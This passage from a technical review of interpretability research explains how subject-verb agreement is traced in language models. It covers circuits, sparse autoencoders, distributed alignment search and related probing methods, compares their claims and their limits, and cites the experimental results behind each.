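The path begins at the subject, where ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 respond to plural nouns. The researchers tested them on the singular and plural forms of 447 nouns and on 144 other words. One neuron in layer 5, for example, had an average activation of 3.3 for plural nouns and −0.1 for both singular nouns and other words. Singular therefore seems to be the circuit's default, unlike in the LSTM of Lakretz and colleagues, which had a separate unit for singular subjects.

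Head 7 in layer 13 then carries the number information to the last word before the verb. It reads from the subject directly and, about half as strongly, from the preposition, which already holds some of that information. The head's output has 256 dimensions before it enters the residual stream, but one direction accounts for nearly all of its effect on agreement. Patching that direction alone gives a sufficiency of 71%, compared with 68% for the whole head and −3% for the other 255 dimensions.

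The researchers found this direction with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping the activation along it between two sentences switches the model's prediction. Training a structural probe, by contrast, does not involve the model's predictions.

Eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 use the information about grammatical number at the last word. One is active after plural subjects and raises the probability of *are*, *were* and *have* while lowering that of *is*, *was* and *has*. A second does the opposite after singular subjects, and a third adds to its effect. The other five weaken agreement, and replacing all of them with their averages increases the gap by about a quarter. Yao and colleagues kept these five in the circuit because they wanted to describe the model's mechanism, not maximise the circuit's score.

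Replacing the whole circuit's activations with their averages reduces the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity score of 78%. Swapping its activations between the two sentences of a pair changes the gap to −2.29, a sufficiency score of 83%. Including every neuron in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, raises each score by only five percentage points.

These joint scores don't isolate the effect of the ten early neurons, because the test also replaces the output of the head they feed. That head alone scores 67% and 68%.

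The researchers then applied the circuit, without changing it, to other sentences.

| Sentence type | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| No second noun | The guard | 67% | 78% |
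| Wikipedia text | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

The circuit also worked with 13 new subjects and 36 new pairs of verb forms. However, the test on natural text is less demanding than it sounds, because nearly all of its 80 sentence openings consist of *The*, a noun and a prepositional phrase, much like the template used to find the circuit.

The circuit clearly failed when an adverb came between the subject and the verb. After "The guard near the doctors often", the model still strongly preferred the correct verb, but the circuit's sufficiency dropped to 42%, so other components must carry much of the number information in such sentences. Yao and colleagues suspect that the later neurons work only immediately after a noun phrase. This is plausible if "noun phrase" means the whole subject, since the circuit works after *liked* in "The guard that the doctor liked".

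The circuit also leaves out some known contributors, including a second attention head in layer 15 and neurons at the preposition. It excludes the feed-forward block in layer 0, which the researchers think may create the number information, because replacing that block's output with its average damages the model's predictions too broadly for a useful test.

### Agreement circuits in other models

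*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) had already reported a similar arrangement in Google's Gemma 2B. By coincidence, the main head there is also head 7 in layer 13. It adds a subject-number signal along one direction, and neurons in the later feed-forward blocks respond to it. The most important neuron activates positively for plural subjects, promoting plural verbs, and negatively for singular subjects, promoting singular verbs.

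They found the direction with English sentences and then used it on Spanish ones. Adding it to the head's output made the model choose plural verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting it did the reverse. The model's other top predictions stayed mostly the same. Chi and colleagues had shown that a structural probe can transfer between languages, but this experiment shows that a model uses a shared direction, at least for grammatical number in two related languages.

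Two other Gemma models had a similar head, but in Gemma 2 2B the English direction completely reversed the Spanish preference only for plural subjects.

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compares languages by patching every head and correlating the maps of the heads' effects. A high correlation would show that two languages depend on the same heads. This would be weaker evidence than the Spanish experiment, because the same head could carry number in a different direction for each language.

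A one-head account may fit some models much better than others. In GPT-2 Small, *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) found no single attention head with a strong, consistent effect when the subject's number changed. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) also found no circuit in GPT-2 whose removal substantially reduced agreement, and suggests that several circuits may perform the same task.

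### Sparse autoencoders and feature circuits

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer an alternative to circuits made of polysemantic neurons. An SAE is a separate network, trained after the language model, that describes each activation vector x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each vᵢ is the direction of one feature, fᵢ is that feature's activation, and b is a constant vector. An encoder computes the activations from x, and a decoder multiplies them by the directions to rebuild x. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the sum of the activations, so most features are inactive on any given word.

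In the earlier example of two neurons, the direction (0.6, 0.8) represented "plural subject" and (0.8, −0.6) represented "politics". Suppose an SAE has learned these two directions, as well as (1, 0) and (0, 1). It could describe the vector (1.2, 1.6) as 2 × (0.6, 0.8), or as 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1). Both are exact, but the activations add up to 2 in the first description and 2.8 in the second. The penalty is therefore lower for the first description, which has one active feature, "plural subject".

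Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used SAE features to study agreement in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model than pythia-1b. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and residual stream of each layer, with 64 times as many features as each vector has numbers. Instead of patching every feature, they estimated the effects from gradients at ten points between its two activations. They then kept the features with the largest effects and measured how much of the model's behaviour survived without the rest:

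faithfulness = (gap with only the circuit intact − gap with everything averaged) / (normal gap − gap with everything averaged)

If the normal gap is 3, averaging everything gives 0, and keeping only the circuit gives 2.4, the circuit's faithfulness is 80%. This is a stricter test than the sufficiency score of Yao and colleagues, because it removes the components outside the circuit.

Averaged over four types of agreement sentence, a feature circuit with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, while a circuit of ordinary neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. A node is usually one feature at one position, but it can also be an SAE's whole error vector. The errors contain 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model. A small feature circuit can therefore depend on large, unexplained parts of the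 activations.

Marks and colleagues examined by hand a circuit of 86 nodes for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like". Some features detect the main subject's grammatical number and directly promote matching verb forms. On a second path, features that detect the boundary of a relative clause or prepositional phrase help carry the number to the end of the clause. The model handles prepositional phrases with much the same features.

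Boundary detectors are closer to syntax than a direction for "plural" is. However, the researchers set a high threshold to keep the number of nodes manageable, so the circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21. It accounts for about a fifth of the model's preference for the correct verb.

### Neurons can be as sparse as features

*Sparse Feature Circuits* counted any single coordinate of a component's output as a "neuron". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this definition made neurons look worse than they are. They instead used the activations of the hidden units inside the feed-forward block, before the block converts them into its output.

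The difference matters because the nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, which makes the model more likely to use individual units for particular purposes. The block's output has no preferred axes, for much the same reason that the rows of a structural probe's matrix are arbitrary.

On the same agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. They were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits until Arora and colleagues also used RelP to choose the units. With both changes, circuits of about 200 neurons were almost perfectly faithful, and replacing those neurons' activations with their averages removed nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. This matched the results with SAE features, without having to train SAEs or include their error terms.

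The result weakens one argument for SAEs, but a small circuit isn't necessarily easy to understand. A neuron that matters for agreement can also respond to politics in other texts. The test also removes only feed-forward neurons, so the attention heads can still find the subject and move information between words.

### Would another example or task give the same circuit?

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, propose two further requirements. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that most of its units recur across examples of a task, and specific, meaning that removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit would.

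They tested five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, but not agreement. For each example, they selected the 10% of units with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected in at least half of its examples. Reuse is the average share of an example's selected units that belong to this circuit. The specificity gap is the loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit minus the average loss from removing other tasks' circuits. EAP-IG is another method that estimates patching effects from gradients.

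| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of large components were consistent across examples, but mostly because every task needs many of the same feed-forward blocks. Circuits of neurons were specific to their tasks but changed from one example to the next. In Gemma 2 2B, SAE features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

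The scoring method also affected the result. For the same task, the circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP shared only 23% of their combined components and 16% of their combined neurons.

It isn't clear how far these problems apply to agreement. Template sentences resemble each other more than science questions do, so their circuits are likely to be more consistent. The circuit in pythia-1b also controlled the verb in several kinds of sentence. Its 18 neurons didn't depend much on the scoring method, since all of them ranked in the top 35 under both RelP and a method based on integrated gradients. But average scores can hide differences between sentences, and Yao and colleagues measured only the effect on agreement, without testing whether removing the 18 neurons would damage other abilities.

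### Does the model need a given feature?

Researchers usually label an SAE feature by the text that activates it most. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that such labels are correlational, since they don't show what changes when the feature is absent. They instead used the model's weights to predict which words each feature promotes. Only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models clearly promoted a coherent group of words. When they removed such features from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the score of the predicted word changed more than for matched controls in 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the layer.

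*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that respond to a single word and its variants. Removing one typically lowered the model's score for that word, and the effect was significant in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. But the lost information was often available elsewhere. With SAEs from the LlamaScope collection, the word stayed close to its original rank in 96% to 98% of cases, compared with 62% to 71% for most of the other SAEs.

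Cho and colleagues conclude that a feature's causal role depends on how its SAE was trained. However, the LlamaScope SAEs came from Llama-based models and the others in this comparison came from Gemma models, so differences between the language models could also partly explain the result. Neither study tested features for grammatical number, but both give reason to check by intervention whether a feature labelled "plural subject" has the effect its label suggests.

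### Which noun is the subject?

The circuit in pythia-1b shows how the model moves the subject's number to the verb, but not how it identifies the subject. The circuit's plural detectors respond to plural nouns even when only *The* precedes them, so they would presumably also respond to *cabinets* in "The key to the cabinets". To predict *is*, the model has to give the number of *key* more influence than that of *cabinets*. The circuit contains an attention head that could do this, but it doesn't show what determines which word the head attends to.

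Patching between *key* and *keys* is poorly suited to finding a component that locates the subject. The subject is in the same place in both sentences, so such a component will usually behave the same way in both and have a sufficiency near zero, like the second head in the invented example. The boundary detectors found by Marks and colleagues are one candidate, but they come from a different model, and their circuit explains only a fifth of the behaviour.

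A better test would keep the nouns and their order the same but change which one is the subject. "The guard near the doctors" needs *is*, while "Near the guard, the doctors" needs *are*. Patching between such sentences could reveal components that identify the subject instead of those that only carry its number, although the word positions don't line up exactly.

Even a full account of how a model chooses between singular and plural verbs would cover only one edge of the syntax tree, the one between subject and verb. In "she saw the man with the telescope", no verb form depends on whether *with* attaches to *saw* or to *man*, so an agreement circuit can't show how a model represents the difference between those two structures.

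## The methods compared by unit, coverage and strength of claim

The methods differ in unit, coverage and strength of claim, and these can vary separately. The unit is the part of the model that a method examines or changes. Coverage ranges from a single verb form after one kind of phrase to every edge of every tree. The strength of the claim ranges from showing that a property is decodable, to showing that the model uses it, to showing that identified components compute it. Calling a structural probe coarse and a circuit fine conflates these three differences.

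| Method | Unit | Coverage | Claim supported | Commonest way to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label probe | A word's whole vector at one layer | One property, such as part of speech, for all words | The property is decodable | The probe learns the labels from word identity |
| Structural probe | A subspace of the vectors at one layer | Every edge of the unlabelled tree, in any sentence | A linear map can decode tree distances | The probe relies on cues that accompany syntax, such as nearness and word meaning |
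| Probe-guided edit | The directions the probe responds to | Sentences where the choice between two trees affects a word | The model uses something that the edit changed | The edit changes more than the tree, or changes a copy that the model ignores |
| Neuron correlation | One neuron | One property | The property is decodable from that neuron | The neuron also responds to other things, or has no effect on the output |
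| Head or neuron ablation | One head or neuron | One behaviour, such as agreement | The behaviour depends on that component | Removal does general damage, or other components compensate |
| Circuit | A set of heads, neurons or features, with their connections | One behaviour, usually in a few sentence templates | These components account for the behaviour | The circuit omits components that matter in other sentences |

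### A smaller unit does not make a stronger claim

Neuron correlation has the smallest unit in the table and one of the weakest claims. In the invented model, position 212 alone records the subject's number perfectly, but the model does not use it. Editing a vector through a distance probe has a coarser unit, since it can change all 1,024 numbers in a BERT-large vector. It still supports a stronger claim because it is an intervention, and such edits shifted BERT's predictions between *was* and *were*.

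Two reviews of the field distinguish observing a network from intervening on it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka use this distinction as one criterion for classifying methods and scope, from single neurons to circuits, as another. Their only other criterion is the researcher's task, such as finding a circuit, so they don't classify methods by how much of the language each one covers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* requires a mechanistic study to examine the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervention. An ordinary probe meets only the first requirement, but it can become mechanistic if researchers use the directions it finds to intervene on the model.

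A small unit can weaken a causal test, because removing one neuron may have no effect if others carry the same information. The main advantage of a small unit is that researchers know where it is in the model. Once they have identified an attention head, they can investigate which words it reads from and which neurons use its output, neither of which they can learn from a probe's subspace.

Strong claims tend to have narrow coverage because showing that a model uses a property requires an output that should change with that property. Agreement provides one for the edge between subject and verb, but many other edges have no such output. A structural probe doesn't need one because it is evaluated against the annotations in a treebank.

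### Learning a subspace from interventions

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Yao and colleagues used to find the number direction in pythia-1b, identifies a subspace, as a probe does, but relies on evidence from interventions, as circuit analysis does. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS to test whether a network implements a given algorithm. In earlier tests of this kind, researchers assumed that each variable in the algorithm had its own group of neurons, and searched for the groups by trial and error. DAS instead learns a subspace from the effects of interventions, whereas a probe learns one from labels.

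The researcher starts with a small algorithm that has a named intermediate variable, such as "store the subject's number, then choose the matching verb". Training then repeats these steps over many pairs of sentences:

1. Run the model on a source sentence, "The keys to the cabinet", and store the vector at one layer and position.
2. Run it on a base sentence, "The key to the cabinet", up to the same point.
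3. Multiply both vectors by an orthogonal matrix R, which expresses them on new axes.
4. Replace the base vector's values on the first k axes with those of the source vector.
5. Multiply by the inverse of R, put the result back into the model, and run the remaining layers.
6. Adjust R by gradient descent so that the model becomes more likely to give the algorithm's answer after the same swap, here *are*. The model's own weights stay fixed.

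The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test swaps after which the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis. If R left the vectors unchanged, DAS would reduce to patching k coordinates.

With a single direction **a** of length 1, the swap is

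new vector = base + (**a** · source − **a** · base) **a**

INLP, the removal method in "Amnesic Probing", deletes a vector's component along a direction, whereas this formula replaces it with the component from another sentence.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for new axes with a tiny network that computes "and". Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two hidden units:

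h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. A researcher might guess that h₁ stores the first input. If the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1), swapping in the source's first input should change the answer to "true". But patching h₁ gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays "false". If the researcher first rotates the hidden vector by 20 degrees, the new axes are the two inputs. Swapping the first axis then gives a sum of 1.88 and changes the answer as predicted, so a researcher who tested only single neurons would wrongly reject a correct account of this network.

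DAS reached 100% accuracy in both of Geiger and colleagues' main experiments. In one, a language model had learned to judge whether a sentence implies another that differs from it by one word. A subspace behaved as if it encoded the relation between the two words, for example that *dog* entails *mammal*. Closer inspection showed that it represented the two words separately, not the relation. A perfect score therefore doesn't guarantee that a subspace stores the variable the researcher had in mind. A subspace that seemed to encode "*keys* is the subject of *rust*" could also store only the two words.

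The original method also requires the researcher to find k, the number of dimensions, by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method with Boundless DAS, which learns k during training.

### DAS and linear probes on the same tasks

If a probe's direction is the one the model uses, swapping activations along it should work about as well as swapping them along a direction found by DAS. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) makes this comparison on 29 English tasks. Besides agreement, the tasks cover words such as *ever* that need a negative context, sentences with misleading openings, and questions whose parts are far apart. Each task uses pairs of grammatical sentence beginnings that call for different next words, such as "The author near the senators" (*is*) and "The authors near the senators" (*are*).

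CausalGym tested seven ways of choosing a single direction in the Pythia models and applied the same swap to each. DAS trained its direction on the effect of the swap. The linear probe used its weights as the direction, and difference in means subtracted the average vector for one label from the average for the other.

The effect of a swap is a log odds ratio. In the notation used for the agreement circuit, it is

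effect = G_b − G_swap

An effect of 6 means the swap multiplied the odds of the other word by about 400. The researchers took the position with the largest average effect at each layer, then averaged over layers and tasks.

| Source of the direction | Effect, pythia-1b | Selectivity, pythia-1b | Effect, pythia-6.9b | Selectivity, pythia-6.9b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
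| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in averages | 3.17 | 3.09 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS had almost three times the effect of the linear probe in both models, but it was less selective. Selectivity here is the effect on the real task minus the effect on a control task in the style of Hewitt and Liang. The control replaces the two correct words with *dog* and *give*, so that a swap from singular to plural should make the model say *give*. Nothing in English links plural subjects to *give*, yet DAS could often find a direction that produced this result. In pythia-6.9b, only about a quarter of its effect survived the subtraction. (The probe's selectivity can exceed its effect because its swaps sometimes move the arbitrary words the wrong way.)

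Arora and colleagues attribute much of DAS's advantage to its access to the model's outputs during training, and their results for individual tasks support this. They also tried replacing the whole vector with the one from the other sentence, which transfers everything the model encodes at that position. Swapping along only one direction should rarely have a much larger effect.

| Model | Choice of word | Model's accuracy | DAS | Linear probe | Whole vector |
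|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-14m | *is* or *are* after a prepositional phrase | 77% | 3.47 | 3.15 | 3.28 |
| pythia-14m | *ever* or *never* | 38% | 5.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| pythia-31m | *is* or *are* after a prepositional phrase | 77% | 3.62 | 3.28 | 3.31 |
| pythia-31m | *ever* or *never* | 84% | 6.09 | 2.22 | 2.15 |

For agreement, the three swaps have similar effects, so in these small models a probe trained only on labels finds nearly the same direction that the model uses for number. For *ever* and *never*, pythia-14m does worse than chance and swapping the whole vector has almost no effect, but the DAS swap still has a large effect. It must produce a vector that is unlike either sentence's and that the later layers happen to turn into the desired word. DAS can therefore create a behaviour instead of finding the mechanism behind an existing one.

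DAS can still help locate information. In pythia-1b, Arora and colleagues studied sentences like "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", where *No* makes the continuation *any* possible. Information about negation appeared at *that* in early layers, at *has* in the middle layers and at *landed* later on. DAS and the linear probe largely agreed on this route, but the researchers didn't identify any heads or neurons along it. DAS also found some effect at every checkpoint, even before training, so its effects should be compared with those in an untrained model.

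### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

The dispute over how powerful a probe should be thus returns in causal research. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what DAS could show if it replaced the matrix R with any reversible function. They prove that a perfect alignment then exists between any network and any algorithm, on five assumptions:

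- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
- No two inputs produce the same vector at any layer.
- At every layer, some vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task, as the algorithm does.

The argument depends mainly on two of these assumptions. The first is that every sentence has its own vector, so a flexible enough map can identify the sentence and write the value of the algorithm's variable on the chosen axes. After the swap, the reverse map has to produce a vector that gives the algorithm's answer, and the second assumption, about outputs, guarantees that such a vector exists. The map itself can therefore carry out the algorithm. Pimentel, a co-author, had used the first assumption in 2020 to argue that a model's vectors contain all the information in the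 sentence.

In sentences that follow the template "The guard near the doctors", an algorithm that finds the subject through the syntax tree and one that copies the number of the second word would both always get verb agreement right. With no limit on the map, DAS could align the model perfectly with either algorithm, so the result would not tell us whether the model uses syntax.

Sutter and colleagues tested this on openings such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be *Juana*. Their algorithm stores whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. They compared linear maps with reversible neural networks on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters.

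The non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly weighted models of every size. They also aligned it, though less accurately, with the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, neither of which can do the task. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map aligned the algorithm with it almost perfectly at every checkpoint. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own did. The experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can solve the task.

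Flexible maps can also remove differences between layers. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps aligned well with the early layers but much less well with the third. Non-linear maps showed no such drop, so a conclusion about where the network stores a variable can depend on the kind of map used.

Sutter and colleagues agree that their proof doesn't apply to linear maps, but restricting the map in this way assumes that the model stores the variable linearly, which may be false for some variables. They see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow the map. They also concede that their proof shows only that a perfect map exists, not that it could be learned from limited data or would work on new inputs. Their experimental results can't be dismissed on those grounds, because they scored the maps on held-out examples.

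Restricting the map to be linear is necessary but not sufficient, since DAS produced *dog* and *give* with a single linear direction. A convincing result must also beat controls with arbitrary outputs and untrained models. The number direction in pythia-1b passes another useful check, because swapping it has about the same effect as swapping the whole output of its attention head. The evidence would be stronger still if a direction learned from one construction worked in another without retraining, since a map that had only fitted the training pairs would probably fail that test.

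### Roles and fillers

These methods might also be related more directly, if they all exploit the same structure in a model's vectors. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose tensor product representations as that structure. In this older formalism, each word is a filler bound to a role, such as subject or object:

sentence vector = W (cat ⊗ subject + chases ⊗ verb + mouse ⊗ object) + b

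The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. W is a matrix that maps the resulting products into the model's vector space, and b is a constant vector.

Suppose *cat* is (2, 1), *mouse* is (0, 3), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). If we ignore the verb, "the cat chases the mouse" becomes a two-column table with *cat* in the subject column and *mouse* in the object column. "The mouse chases the cat" swaps the columns. Adding the word vectors alone would give (2, 4) for both sentences. Binding each word to its role keeps the sentences distinct, and a linear operation can recover the filler of any role.

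Zhang and McCoy derive several interpretability methods from this formula, treating them as different operations on the same representation. A linear probe for the subject recovers the filler of the subject role. An SAE feature corresponds to one filler in one role, such as "*actor* as subject". Activation patching changes the filler but keeps the role.

The test used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The models included three large language models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, each represented by its vector at the full stop. The fitted formula explained more than 60% of the variation in these vectors, and more than 90% for three further models designed to produce sentence vectors.

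They then built probes and SAEs directly from the fitted formula. The probes were largely as accurate as trained ones. The SAEs explained 96% of the variation on average across the six models, compared with about 98% for ordinary SAEs. For patching, they used prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the". They changed only the subject's filler, and the effects across layers and positions had a correlation above 0.999 with those of ordinary patching in all three language models.

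This is good evidence that one structure can support all three methods in such sentences. It is much weaker evidence about syntax, because every sentence has the same form. The subject is always the second word, so the "subject" role could just as well be a "second word" role. Sentences with words before the subject, or passive sentences in the fitted data, could distinguish the two roles.

The formula also doesn't include roles nested inside other roles, which a syntax tree would require. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", for example, *cabinet* has a role inside the subject phrase. Zhang and McCoy leave syntax trees to future work. Their formula also describes how one vector represents a whole sentence, whereas a structural probe measures distances between the vectors of different words.

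### When a simpler method is enough

*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends choosing a method by the question and the resources required. Behavioural tests need only a model's outputs, so they suit broad checks and noticing when a new version has become worse. Probes suit finding where information is decodable and detecting a property early. Mechanistic analysis takes more computing and researchers' time, and slows each round of experiments.

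According to the review, that effort is justified for four purposes: detecting intentions that a model's outputs hide, explaining how a model produces a behaviour, verifying that it lacks a capability, and giving guarantees beyond the inputs tested. These purposes call for mechanistic evidence, but current methods do not reliably achieve them, and the review acknowledges that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete. Showing that a capability is absent is especially difficult with an incomplete explanation, because the missing components may supply it, as they seem to for agreement after an adverb in pythia-1b.

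BLiMP is enough to show whether one model makes fewer agreement errors than another, and a structural probe is enough to compare how well a model's layers encode a treebank's trees. Showing that the model uses those trees requires an intervention, but not a circuit. Explaining how the model finds the subject *keys* and carries its number to the verb does require a circuit.
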